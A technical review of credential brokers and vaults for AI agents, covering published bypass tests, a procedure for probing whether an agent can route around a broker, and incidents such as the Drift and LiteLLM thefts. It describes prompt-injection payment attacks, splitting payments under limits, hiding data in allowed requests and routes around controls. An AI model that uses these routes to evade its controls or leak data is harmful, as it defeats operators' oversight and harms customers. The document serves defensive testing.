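On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on Corvic's vault, in which agents name a connector and never receive a key. They decided what each probe should find before running code in the product's sandbox. One used a connector for GitHub and the other used one for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

Most of the probes looked for the secret. The code searched the sandbox's 20 environment variables, 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials, and the headers of a request it had prepared for GitHub. It also called three echo services, websites that send back a copy of each request they receive. If the vault had attached a key to those requests, the key would have appeared in the replies.

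A search that finds no key proves little by itself, because a sandbox with no network connection, or a vault that never attaches keys, would give the same result. The experiments therefore needed a positive control, a call that must succeed. The code requested the user profile from GitHub without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned the profile of a signed-in user, which showed that the vault was adding a working key. The negative controls, in which the key must not appear, were the calls to the echo services and a call to OpenAI's API, which rejected the request because it had no key.

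All 16 probes met their expected security outcome, but the FRED connector did not work. The vault was set to put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure did not lower the count. But it weakens the FRED experiment, which had no successful authenticated call of its own. The key's absence from the echo services' replies could mean that the vault restricted it correctly or that the vault never attached it to any request.

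The researchers are frank about how much they left out. They did not test:

- redirects, where a permitted site sends the request on to another one
- DNS rebinding, where an attacker changes which machine a permitted name points to
- the capture of tokens when the vault renews them
- session data in the Model Context Protocol
- tools that operate a browser
- an attacker who controls the permitted service itself

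They also did not verify the vault's encryption, the separation between customers, the completeness of its logs, or its rules for requests to hosts other than those they tried. They ran no repeated trials, and their search for token-shaped text could miss a credential in an unfamiliar format. They left tests in which the vault must refuse a request under an explicit policy for future work, so the experiments provide little evidence about the second claim.

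They provide even less evidence about the third. Two probes checked for one kind of direct path, the host's cloud identity, by calling the addresses from which programs on Amazon's and Google's machines can obtain credentials. Both calls timed out after six seconds. But the sandbox could reach the echo services and OpenAI, so its network was open to at least some outside sites. OpenAI refused the call because it carried no key. Nobody tried the call with a valid key obtained elsewhere, which is what an agent with a leftover credential would do.

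### CapSeal against two baselines

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal, the broker that builds and sends each request itself, with two systems that give the agent the secret directly. Scripts ran fixed prompts over both HTTP and SSH in each of three situations: a legitimate request, an attempt to make the agent reveal its credential, and an attempt to use the credential on a host, path or command outside the permitted scope.

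| Share of trials in which | HTTP, both baselines | HTTP, CapSeal | SSH, both baselines | SSH, CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The credential leaked | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorised use succeeded | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The legitimate request succeeded | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

CapSeal showed a benefit only in the HTTP leakage test, where both baselines leaked the API key every time and CapSeal never did. Legitimate requests still worked. This is convincing evidence that the mechanism works, since a key that never reaches the agent cannot appear in its output. However, the trials were scripted and used fixed prompts, so they do not measure how often a real agent would leak a key.

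The SSH leakage result is uninformative because the baselines did not leak either. The results for unauthorised use are uninformative for the same reason in both protocols. An agent that holds a bare SSH key should be able to run commands that CapSeal would refuse, so a rate of zero in the baselines suggests that the attack never worked. Jin and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.037 for unauthorised use, which is what 100 trials without a success would give. More trials would narrow the interval but would not improve the comparison. A better test would use an attack that succeeds when the agent holds the key and run the same attack through the broker.

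Leong met the same problem in an earlier test of four models, each of which saw a forged record calling for a forbidden action. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the action in at least 99.4% of trials, so the external check had attempts to block. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted it, and Leong calls that comparison uninformative. No forbidden action was executed with the check in place, but Leong points out that this result held "by construction", because the check rejects any call without a valid token.

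### Nine thousand requests to the Sovereign Execution Broker

He and Yu tested their cloud broker by injecting nine kinds of fault or attack, with 1,000 cases of each. The broker rejected every case, and no forbidden change took effect.

| Injected scenario | What stopped it |
|---|---|
| A change without a valid certificate | The broker's signature check |
| A request that differs from its certificate | The broker's comparison of the two |
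| A certificate used a second time | The broker's database of used numbers |
| An outdated policy version | The broker's version check |
| An outdated revocation number | The broker's revocation check |
| No connection to the revocation service | The broker, once its five-second memory of the last answer expired |
| A malformed certificate | The broker's parser |
| A subnet that changed after approval | The broker's drift check |
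| A forbidden parameter, such as a different port | The broker's proxy |

The right-hand column shows that a component of the broker rejected the request in every row, so every request must have gone to the broker. The experiment is limited because none of its nine scenarios has the agent call Amazon's cloud or Kubernetes directly under another identity.

That omission matters because the first of the seven threats in He and Yu's threat model is an agent that calls the cloud service directly with a standing credential. Another is an agent that uses a temporary session on resources the session was not issued for. No row in the table tests the cloud platform against either threat. Theorem 1 only assumes that the target would reject the direct call, and the experiments do not test that assumption.

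The large number of runs also adds little evidence, because a signature check that rejects one forged certificate will almost certainly reject the next 999 of the same kind. The runs are good evidence that the broker's code works as He and Yu designed it to, at least for the faults they thought of. To find out whether the broker is the only route, an operator would learn more from a single call that bypasses it using a forgotten deployment key.

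### Tests that looked for other routes

The three studies above mostly test the mediator. Millstone and colleagues also test their mediator, a policy proxy. They assume that the agent cannot bypass it, then check that the released software follows their model. This is a sensible way to test software, but exclusivity is a property of a particular deployment, so a developer who tests only the broker cannot show that exclusivity holds in customers' deployments.

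Two other 2026 papers did go looking for routes around a control. Neither is about an execution broker, but their methods carry over.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, describe SpecHarness, a system that enforces written requirements on an agent's work and blocks some actions in advance. For each action they hoped to block, they mapped the tools, subprocesses and file stores through which the agent might produce the same effect, then ran 1,628 tests against those routes. All 220 attempts at direct access failed, but 11 other tests bypassed the blocks: four through a subprocess, three by exploiting the handling of paths, two through an alternate path and two through a fallback path.

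Testing only the obvious direct calls would have revealed nothing wrong. Li and colleagues removed every route with an unresolved bypass from their claim, leaving a claim of prevention for only 110 of the system's 250 mandatory requirements. The system checks the other 140 after the action. The smaller claim is more believable than a claim about all 250, but it depends on the map being complete and excludes undeclared outside channels.

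Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, measured how many of an agent's actions a control checks. They used scripts instead of a language model to make a real agent program carry out the same 15 actions each time. A separate sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, recorded what happened. They compared that record with the control's own log and classified each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something else, such as a network block.

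One setup combined a Microsoft gateway with the agent program's own permission checks. It checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a control that works inside the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but missed one network message and all seven tool calls.

Those runs covered only four of the 15 routes that Toyoda and colleagues identified, and for the other 11 they rely on reasoning about the designs. They call an action "bypassed" if it avoided the check, but with a broker, a target that demands a credential might still have refused it. If an action was "checked", the control may still have decided wrongly.

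### Guidance for testing a real deployment

Much of the available guidance concerns what to build. Kenney and colleagues summarise recommendations from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as keeping tokens away from the model, granting minimum permissions and authorising actions outside the model. An operator who follows this advice still has to check whether the agent can bypass the broker.

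*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to a test procedure. It advises operators to choose one deployed agent and examine what its running process can do, instead of trusting the architecture diagram. The operators list every destructive action the agent can take without a new human decision, including actions through other services and calls that create credentials or change policy. For each action, they record which identity enforces the limit, which resources the action can affect, and what they observed to show whether it is allowed. The book also suggests testing whether any identity within the agent's reach can delete both the data and its backups.

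The procedure below combines this advice with the methods of the published tests. Its example is an agent that should be able to open issues on a code host only through a broker.

### List every identity that the target accepts

The operator starts by listing who has access at the code host, because a search of the agent's machine finds only the credentials left there. The list should include every user, personal token, deployment key, connected application and automated job that can open an issue, as well as identities that can obtain this permission indirectly, such as an administrator account that can create new tokens. The operator then removes each identity that has no current purpose and notes why the others need access.

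If the code host should accept only the broker, the list should end up with one entry. If developers also need access, the list shows which accounts the operator has to prevent the agent from using.

This step can miss routes that need no identity, such as an email address that turns messages into issues. It can also miss indirect authority, as when an account has no permission to open issues but can edit an automated job that opens them. The list also depends on the code host's administration pages, which may not show tokens issued by a connected sign-on system.

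### Make direct calls that should fail

Next, the operator tries to open an issue without the broker, using a test repository so that a success does no harm. The attempts have to come from the agent's own environment, with the same user account, tools and network, because a refusal on an administrator's laptop doesn't show that the same attempt would fail on the agent's machine.

Testing a single call is not enough to establish exclusivity. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) sets out checks for each family of side effects, including files, shell commands, network calls, code repositories, stored memory and messages to other agents. If any route in a family avoids the checkpoint, the paper's guarantee does not cover that route. For a code host, a tester might try the API, the command-line client, a signed-in browser, a git push that triggers an automated job, and a request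 to another agent that has its own access.

Each call that should fail needs a matching call that should succeed, so the same issue must appear in the test repository when it is sent through the broker. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of a boundary that nobody can bypass, which requires that at least one way of carrying out the action exists and that every such way passes through the boundary. Without the first requirement, a broken broker that never carries out an action would count as perfectly secure.

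The direct call needs a check of its own, because a request with a spelling mistake in the address will also fail. The operator can send it once from a permitted machine with a valid credential to confirm that it works. The reason for each refusal matters too:

- A timeout suggests that the network blocked the call, though the service may simply have been slow.
- A message that authentication is missing shows that the agent reached the code host without a credential. An agent that finds one may get through.
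- A message that the identity lacks permission shows that the code host recognised the credential and refused it.
- A complaint about the request's format, like the one from FRED, shows nothing about access.

A further test can show whether the code host refuses unapproved credentials or the agent simply lacks one. The operator can create a credential for a test account that is not on the approved list, put it in the agent's environment, and make the call with it. If the code host refuses the call, the boundary does not depend on keeping the agent's machine free of leftover credentials. If the call succeeds, any leftover token with the same access would also work.

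Direct calls can only test routes that somebody thought of, and the 11 failures that Li and colleagues found were mostly in less obvious places. A harmless call may also be subject to different rules from a harmful one. For example, the code host might block the test account from opening an issue but allow it to delete a branch, and the operator can't infer whether an account can write from whether it can read.

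A tester can check the claim about secrecy by using a marked, worthless credential and watching where it goes. *CredLeakBench* (2026), a set of tests for credential leaks, uses newly made fake secrets and relies on a record of network traffic, never the agent's own account, to decide whether one has leaked. An agent may falsely report that it kept a secret, or may not know that a tool sent it.

### Match the target's log against the broker's

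Hartman's draft recommended watching services' own logs for calls that did not come through the broker. A second log is necessary because the agent's log may be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) compares two situations with identical agent logs. In one, the agent did only what the log shows. In the other, it also sent an unauthorised message and left it out of the log. Nobody can tell the two apart from that log alone, but they can if a gateway independently recorded the message. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's log lists only three of the four emails in the gateway's record.

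The broker's log has the same weakness for calls that avoid the broker, so the independent record has to come from the code host.

Suppose the code host's log shows 203 new issues in a week, all in repositories where only the broker should create them, and the broker's log accounts for 200. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a measure for this kind of comparison, the share of expected events that have a matching record:

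C = M / N

Here N is the 203 issues that should have an entry in the broker's log and M is the 200 that do, so C is about 98.5%. Exclusivity is an all-or-nothing claim, so three unexplained issues are enough to put it in doubt, even though 98.5% would be a good score in many tests. According to the paper, the measure is also meaningless unless somebody has defined in advance which events to expect. If developers may also open issues in those repositories, the operator has to decide before counting which of the 203 should have come from the broker.

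The broker's log and the code host's log should be compared in both directions. An issue with no broker entry may be a bypass. If a broker entry has no matching issue, the request may have failed, or the code host's log may be incomplete, which would weaken any finding of no bypass elsewhere.

Matching on names alone is risky, because someone who steals the broker's key will appear in the code host's log as the broker. Matching on a unique identifier for each request is better. He and Yu's broker attaches single-use certificate identifiers to its sessions, so two changes under one identifier would suggest that someone had copied a session.

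An unmatched entry warrants investigation but does not prove a bypass. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* cautions that a record of mediation may be missing even when mediation took place. The broker could have crashed after opening the issue and before writing to its log.

Even a perfect match cannot rule out an unused route, since such a route leaves no trace in any log. Many services do not log every read, so data leaks are harder to find than changes to data. *An Evidence Model* concludes that gateway logs and independent observers can raise confidence but cannot establish that nothing happened outside the systems they cover. For instance, a sensor on the agent's machine, like the one Toyoda and colleagues used, would not detect what a tool does on the model provider's servers.

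### Repeat the tests after changes

A passed test applies only to the configuration tested. A new tool, a new role at the target, a restored backup or an update to the agent's program can each open a route around the broker, even if the broker itself hasn't changed. Maiti's audit, for example, found exposed keys despite a recent tightening of permissions.

An update can also disable a control. Toyoda and colleagues found that ActPlane would load on only one of the three kernel versions they tried, so an operator who upgraded the operating system might lose the protection while everything else kept working. Their procedure guards against this by sending, before each run, one action that the policy must deny. The run goes ahead only if the control refuses the action and records the refusal. An operator can run the same check, along with a few direct calls, whenever an agent's environment starts.

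Automated code checks are a useful addition to a live test, but they detect less. *Stop Means Stop* describes a program that searches an agent's code for tools that skip the checkpoint. It finds direct calls to functions that the developer has registered, but misses calls that the agent's code assembles while running and calls inside third-party libraries. The paper's operating-system controls close forgotten network routes, but files, shared memory and messages between programs on the same machine need separate controls and therefore separate tests.

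Repeated tests still leave gaps between them. A test on Friday will miss a token that a developer created on Monday and deleted on Thursday, although the code host's log may show that someone used it. The target's owner can also change how the service treats old credentials without telling customers. Running the direct calls on a schedule, as well as after known changes, shortens the time a route around the broker can stay open unnoticed.

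## What harm can an agent still do through the broker?

Even if an operator runs all of these tests and finds no route around the broker, the agent still has residual authority, meaning everything the broker would do if the agent asked. The agent never holds the key, but an attacker who controls its instructions can use that authority too, one request at a time.

An agent can do serious damage with legitimate access alone. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard*, which introduces a control on agents' write access, gives the examples of an agent amending a contract, sending hundreds of replies to customers, or deleting entire database tables.

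### The broker as a confused deputy

The simplest broker adds the right credential to any request it receives. Vinay Thakker, a chief technology officer interviewed in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, calls such a proxy a confused deputy. He also says that a proxy concentrates agents' authority instead of removing it. If ten agents share a proxy that adds a payments key to any request, an agent meant only to sort support tickets can make payments, even though it might have had no payments key without the proxy.

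The broker can block some misuse by checking which agent is asking and what that agent may do, but the check doesn't help when an attacker works through an agent that has the necessary rights. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary, and the payment goes through with a valid credential.

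If a broker held that credential, it would receive a payment request from the finance agent, which is authorized to make payments. The broker could refuse only if it had information showing that the request had started as a task to read invoices.

Kenney and colleagues' threat scores for Corvic's vault reflect this problem. They rated the likelihood and impact of each threat from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. Connectors with too many permissions still had the highest score with the vault in place, falling only from 20 to 15. Indirect prompt injection came next, falling from 25 to 12. They explain that the vault does not resolve this threat because the attack targets the agent's choice of action, not the secret.

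These numbers are expert judgements, not measurements, so a fall from 25 to 12 does not mean that the vault halves the risk. The researchers suggest running an established prompt injection benchmark against the vault to measure the remaining risk.

### An agent with a payments connector

Suppose a company's agent reads invoices that arrive by email and pays them through a payments connector. The broker holds the key. An attacker emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to send money to the attacker's account. The company adds five controls, each on top of the ones before:

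| Control added | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Host limit: the key goes only to the payments service | Sending the key to the attacker's server | Any operation at the service, including a payment of 50,000 euros to the attacker |
| Method limit: only GET and POST requests | Cancelling a scheduled payment with a DELETE request | The same payment, because real payments also use POST |
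| Argument rules: only new payments, of up to 2,000 euros each | The payment of 50,000 euros | 25 payments of 1,900 euros to the attacker |
| List of known payees | Every payment to the attacker's account | A second payment of a supplier's invoice, or an inflated invoice from a dishonest supplier |
| Human approval | Payments that the approver recognises as wrong | Payments that look right, and any that the approver doesn't read |

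The 25 smaller payments add up to 47,500 euros, so the company also needs a limit on the total. Thakker told Help Net Security that agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. He did not say whether those agents used a broker, but a spending cap would have been useful either way.

The runtime defence in *AGATE* (2026) checks each amount against a per-call limit and the remainder of a cumulative limit. The broker has to reserve the amount before it pays, as He and Yu's broker does with its single-use numbers, so that two simultaneous payments cannot both spend the same remaining allowance. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking who may authorise a transaction, makes this reservation in one indivisible step.

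Duplicate payments need a separate control, because a second payment for the same invoice can go to a known supplier and stay within every limit. CapLease, the system in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), limits how many times an agent may use one approval, even if the system crashes or issues a new token for the same action. An attempt is harder to handle when it is unclear whether the payment went through. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules, counts such an attempt against the agent's quota. This is safer for payments, although it may block a legitimate retry.

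The list of payees is only as reliable as its source. *Agenra* warns that a trusted lookup tool can return text that an attacker wrote. If the company updated its list automatically from emailed invoices, an attacker could get on the list by sending an invoice.

A person can catch problems these rules miss, such as an invoice for goods that never arrived. *AGATE* ties each approval to a fingerprint of the request, the session and an expiry time, so that the approval applies only to that exact payment. It accepts only the host program's record of the decision, so planted text claiming the finance director has agreed has no effect.

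Silverlock warns that people who must approve every step soon stop reading the requests, as happened with Windows permission prompts. To ask people less often, Hartman proposes in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* approving low-risk requests automatically, notifying a person about moderate ones and waiting for their approval, and requiring immediate approval with an extra sign-in check for dangerous ones. The company could approve small payments to known suppliers automatically and ask someone about each new payee.

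### Two tests on banking tasks

Kodathala tested a list of known payees on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks and plants hostile instructions in the data it reads. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash each ran 20 pairs of a task and an attack in each condition. The attacker's account resembled a real payee's but was not on the list.

The aiAuthZ gateway blocked all seven attacker-directed calls the models made, including payments, changes to scheduled payments and two password changes. However, neither model had let an attack succeed even without a defence, so the gateway had no successful attacks to prevent. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if it achieves its goal, so an agent can make a suspicious call without the attack succeeding.

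The gateway also blocked legitimate work. When there was no attack, both models completed 100% of their tasks with no defence but 80% with the gateway, because it refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Since one refused payment lowered the score by 20 percentage points, there were probably only five tasks. Fable 5 also fell to 80% with a different defence that marks untrusted text and has no payee list, so a difference of one task could be chance. But a strict payee list will always block the first payment to a new supplier.

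Kodathala notes that any system with the same list would have blocked the same calls. The gateway's check on who sent each message made no difference here, because the agent was acting for its real user when it read the planted instruction.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests a different control, which tracks the types of action an agent has already taken and refuses certain combinations. Muruaga made the test harder by inserting the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, instead of waiting for a model to fall for an attack. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks that sent money succeeded in 75% of cases without the control and in none with it. The success rate of attacks that changed scheduled payments fell from 87.5% to 12.5%.

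In separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, this protection reduced completion of the banking tasks from 68.8% to 50.0%, or to 58.8% when the test simulated a person approving some of the refused actions. Muruaga built the system and ran the tests, but the inserted calls provide better evidence of protection than a trial in which the models resisted every attack.

### Permitted calls that add up to a breach

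An agent may have good reasons to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company. If it reads a document and then emails it to a stranger, a broker that checks each call separately may approve both steps. Kodathala acknowledges this limit in aiAuthZ.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested a similar failure with Qwen3-30B, an openly available model. The agent worked on a calendar task in which each disclosure was permissible but the total could exceed what the calendar's owner had agreed to share. There were 60 runs under each condition:

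| Check on the agent's calls | Runs in which the agent shared too much |
|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary permissions | 22 |
| Whether each action fits the task | 20 |
| Whether total disclosure stays within the agreed limit | 0 |

The third check blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never shared too much even without a check, so the size of the problem depends on the model. Because the third check was built specifically for this failure, Pandey and colleagues treat its success as confirmation that it works as designed.

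Some leaks can't be identified from a single run, even if the broker records all of it. Suppose a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. It offers 10 o'clock when her other appointment is an ordinary meeting, and 11 o'clock when that appointment is a confidential job interview. She is free at both times in either case, so each offer is acceptable by itself. But someone who knows the pattern can infer from an 11 o'clock offer that she has an interview.

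Pandey and colleagues express the rule as a comparison between two runs, t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the task and other non-sensitive inputs, and hi is the sensitive information that the agent can read. D selects the part of hi that may influence the answer, in this case whether each slot is free. The agent's output is obs, and α selects the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as the times on offer. Under this rule, if two runs have the same task and the same free slots, the agent must offer the same times in both.

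The rule compares runs with each other, so any single run satisfies it. A checker that examines one run at a time and never blocks an acceptable run therefore misses every such leak. It can catch these leaks only if it also blocks some acceptable runs, for example by blocking every message once the agent has seen the reason for an appointment.

Nine language models showed the same limit when they judged the assistant's steps one by one. Eight never blocked the leaking example in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it in three. When the models saw both runs together, eight identified the leak every time and one did so in 17 of 30 trials. These results don't show how often agents leak in this way, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not do so in 80 trials.

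Preventing an assistant from misusing private information may be easier than detecting the misuse. If a broker gives a scheduling assistant only the free and busy times, the reason for an appointment cannot affect what the assistant offers. But the assistant also can't use that reason legitimately, such as to decide which meeting would be easiest to move.

### Data in an allowed request

The agent can also leak data in a single request that the broker permits. Thakker's example is a request to read a web page on an approved host, with the stolen data in the query string at the end of the address. In the payments case, the agent could put customer details in the reference field of a small payment to a known but dishonest supplier. The broker would accept the host, method, amount and payee.

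A broker can restrict the reference to an invoice number and check that the invoice exists. Free text is harder to control because an attacker can disguise the data. Thakker thinks inspecting traffic is worthwhile but does not trust it to catch everything, so he would require human approval before an agent that has read untrusted content sends data out or takes a consequential action.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

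Silverlock turns a similar idea into a general design in Cloudflare's Agent Access Model. The system evaluates each action based on the agent, its task and the sensitive resources the task has already touched. An approved template sets the task's maximum permissions before the agent starts. The agent can lose permissions during the task but never gain any.

A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet closes some of an agent's routes before it receives sensitive data. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. It is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. Because the report is sensitive, the system holds it until the agent's routes to the processor and the support desk are closed and every enforcement point has confirmed the change.

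One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The original template allowed support cases, but the system now refuses the request. The agent can still post its summary, which contains status values and totals in a fixed format, with no free text. A separate program checks and stores the summary, and the agent can only ask the system to send that stored version to the finance channel.

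Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through a compromised destination, a summary format that allows too much, or a route outside the system. Broad rules would also block harmless work. The model does not prevent an agent that serves people with different permissions from telling one of them something that person is not allowed to read.

Silverlock supports the model with an argument and a worked example but reports no experiment. The closest evidence comes from Muruaga's tests of a control that also evaluates each action in light of earlier ones. Across four groups of AgentDojo tasks, 75% to 100% of attempts to send out data or money succeeded without the control, and none succeeded with it. But that control forbids listed combinations of actions and does not withhold sensitive data while it closes routes, so the tests do not show how well the Trust Ratchet would work.

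A system that refuses listed pairs of actions depends on the list being complete. Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the list includes, for each such outcome, a pair of actions that the outcome requires, and if the system checks requests one at a time. The system refuses the second action of a pair because the first is already on record. On the InjecAgent benchmark, the full list stopped all 544 data theft attacks, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed one pair.

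Tracking history also doesn't help against a single harmful action that the agent is allowed to take. In the same benchmark, 60.4% of the 510 attacks aimed at direct harm still succeeded with the full list. An attacker can also split an attack across two sessions, because Muruaga's system starts each session with an empty record. Silverlock's design tries to prevent this by carrying the restrictions over to any new task that receives the sensitive data.

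The Trust Ratchet fits the payments case less well. It could close the payment route as soon as the agent reads an email from outside, but the agent has to read invoices to pay them. The company could divide the work so that one agent extracts the supplier, invoice number and amount, and a separately authorised task makes the payment. The second task would still need the payee list and the limits, since the attacker may have chosen the amount.

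### The agent's ticket to the broker

Anyone who obtains the credential an agent presents to the broker may gain the agent's residual authority. Tuskira, a security company, publishes a free gateway that holds credentials for tool servers and model providers. According to Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway*, an agent sends the gateway a key and the name of a profile, which lists the tools the agent may use. The gateway then checks that the profile permits the call and adds the real credential.

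Unless the operator ties each key to one profile, whoever holds a key can name any profile in the request. Suppose a key for an automated build job leaks, and the same gateway has a profile for the payments agent. The thief could name the payments profile and use every tool on its list without seeing the payments key. If the leaked key were tied to Tuskira's sample profile for build jobs, the thief could use only one tool.

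CapSeal ties the ticket to the agent's own process, and Hartman's design ties it to a key on the agent's machine. Both measures make a stolen ticket harder to use, but they don't hinder an attacker who controls the agent.

In Hartman's example, an agent monitors cloud servers, queries a database, opens support tickets and notifies staff, and the broker gives it a separate short-lived token for each step. An attacker who takes control of the agent during the first step can ask the broker for the next token, and the broker may approve the request automatically because querying the database is part of the agent's normal job. Hartman argues that the attacker gets only a token for reading server measurements, which expires within 60 seconds, and cannot reach the other services because their tokens do not exist yet. That holds only if the attacker has stolen the token but does not control the agent.

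## What does a broker cost, and what happens when it fails?

An attacker who takes over the broker can use every credential in its store, for every agent and every target, whereas one who controls only an agent is limited to what the broker permits that agent to do.

Suppose ten agents run on ten machines, each with one key, and an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into any given machine in a year. On average, the company loses half a key a year. If it moves all ten keys to a broker that is just as easy to break into, the average loss stays the same, but the company now has a 5% chance each year of losing all ten at once. On these figures, the broker reduces the average loss only if it is harder to break into than an agent's machine. It usually should be, because it doesn't run commands that a model wrote. A broker also helps by removing extra copies of keys. Real keys tend to have several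 copies, like the secrets in the Shai-Hulud data, and each copy gives an attacker another chance to steal the key.

### Where the secrets go

The broker's trusted computing base includes anything that can read its store or change the code that reads it. Jin and colleagues list CapSeal's broker, policy engine, secret store and audit system. The list should also include the operating system, the broker's software libraries, build system and administrators, and any backups of the store.

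Kodathala accepts that an attacker who fully controls the aiAuthZ gateway's machine defeats the design. The gateway also holds the keys users sign their messages with, so the attacker could forge users' instructions as well as use the stored secrets. The attacker could also rewrite the whole log, and an auditor would notice only if the operator had regularly saved the log's latest hash elsewhere.

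A vault on the agent's own machine may still leave secrets exposed. Willison (2026) lists the files that one piece of malware collected from infected computers, including `~/.vault-token`, where the command-line client for HashiCorp's Vault stores its login token. Anyone with that token can read whatever its owner can read in the vault. If a developer moves ten passwords from ten files into the vault but leaves the token on disk, the malware needs to steal only one file to get them all.

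A broker that never hands out secrets is safer, even on the same machine as the agent, if it runs under an account the agent cannot control. CapSeal does this, but the protection fails against an attacker with administrator rights. Jin and colleagues suggest moving the broker into a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the operating system cannot read, though their prototype doesn't include one. This would prevent the attacker from copying the key, but the attacker could presumably still take over the agent's process and send requests from it. Putting the broker on a separate machine, as Kodathala does, keeps the stored secrets out of reach of someone who controls only the agent's machine.

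### The Salesloft Drift theft

Central stores of credentials were targets before agents became common. In 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets in Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and told affected users to replace their credentials. The incident shows that the operator of a shared store may have to treat many customers' credentials as exposed before it knows which ones the intruder read. Kenney and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every secret.

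The theft from Drift in 2025 went much further. Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites and connect to other services, such as the customer database Salesforce. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for these connections. According to the company's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an attacker with access to Salesloft's GitHub account downloaded the contents of several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows between March and June 2025. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

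From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts, according to an earlier Salesloft update quoted in Security Affairs' *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*. The attacker mainly wanted to find more credentials, such as passwords and AWS keys. BeyondMachines (2025) reports that more than 700 organisations were affected.

The requests were hard to spot because they carried valid tokens and looked like Drift's normal traffic, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. One customer, Toast, discovered on 26 August that someone had accessed its Salesforce account from 12 to 15 August, according to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*.

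Salesloft revoked every connection between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August, and customers had to reconnect. In September it took Drift offline for a security review, which disabled the chatbots on customers' websites. Google Cloud advised customers to replace the credentials for every other application they had connected to Drift.

The case is strong evidence that concentrating credentials is dangerous, because one break-in exposed hundreds of otherwise unconnected companies. It is weaker evidence about execution brokers, because none of these accounts describes Drift as a checkpoint for an untrusted agent. The attacker also stole the tokens and used them directly, so any checks Drift made on its own requests would not have applied. A broker that holds ordinary bearer tokens has the same weakness. Tokens that work only with a hardware-held key, or only from the broker's network, would have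 been harder to use elsewhere.

Nobody outside Salesloft can say which safeguard would have stopped the theft. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account or reached the tokens, or why the company stored them in that cloud environment.

### Two failures at LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs call language models from many companies. Its server can store the keys for those models and give each caller a separate key to the gateway, so it resembles a broker more closely than Drift does.

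On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, then encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the code ran as soon as someone installed the package. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads. The number of victims may be lower, since automated builds can download the same package many times.

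In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran whenever the company built its software. The build system used whatever version of Trivy was current, and that version was malicious. All the build steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so the scanner could read credentials it didn't need. LiteLLM has since begun moving to short-lived publishing credentials and separate environments for tests, scans and releases.

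Both malicious versions contained an altered `proxy_server.py`, a file in the gateway itself. A company that installed one to run its broker would have put the attackers' code in the program that holds the keys, and no check on agents' requests could have stopped it. But LiteLLM believes that customers who used its official server image were not affected, because that image pins its dependencies to specific versions.

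The malware took what it could find on any machine that installed the package, including machines where LiteLLM was only a component of another program. The incident doesn't show that anyone emptied a gateway's store. The malware would have found less to steal on a machine whose keys were all in a broker elsewhere. The incident therefore supports credential isolation for machines that use a broker, and it also shows that the broker's own software supply chain needs protection.

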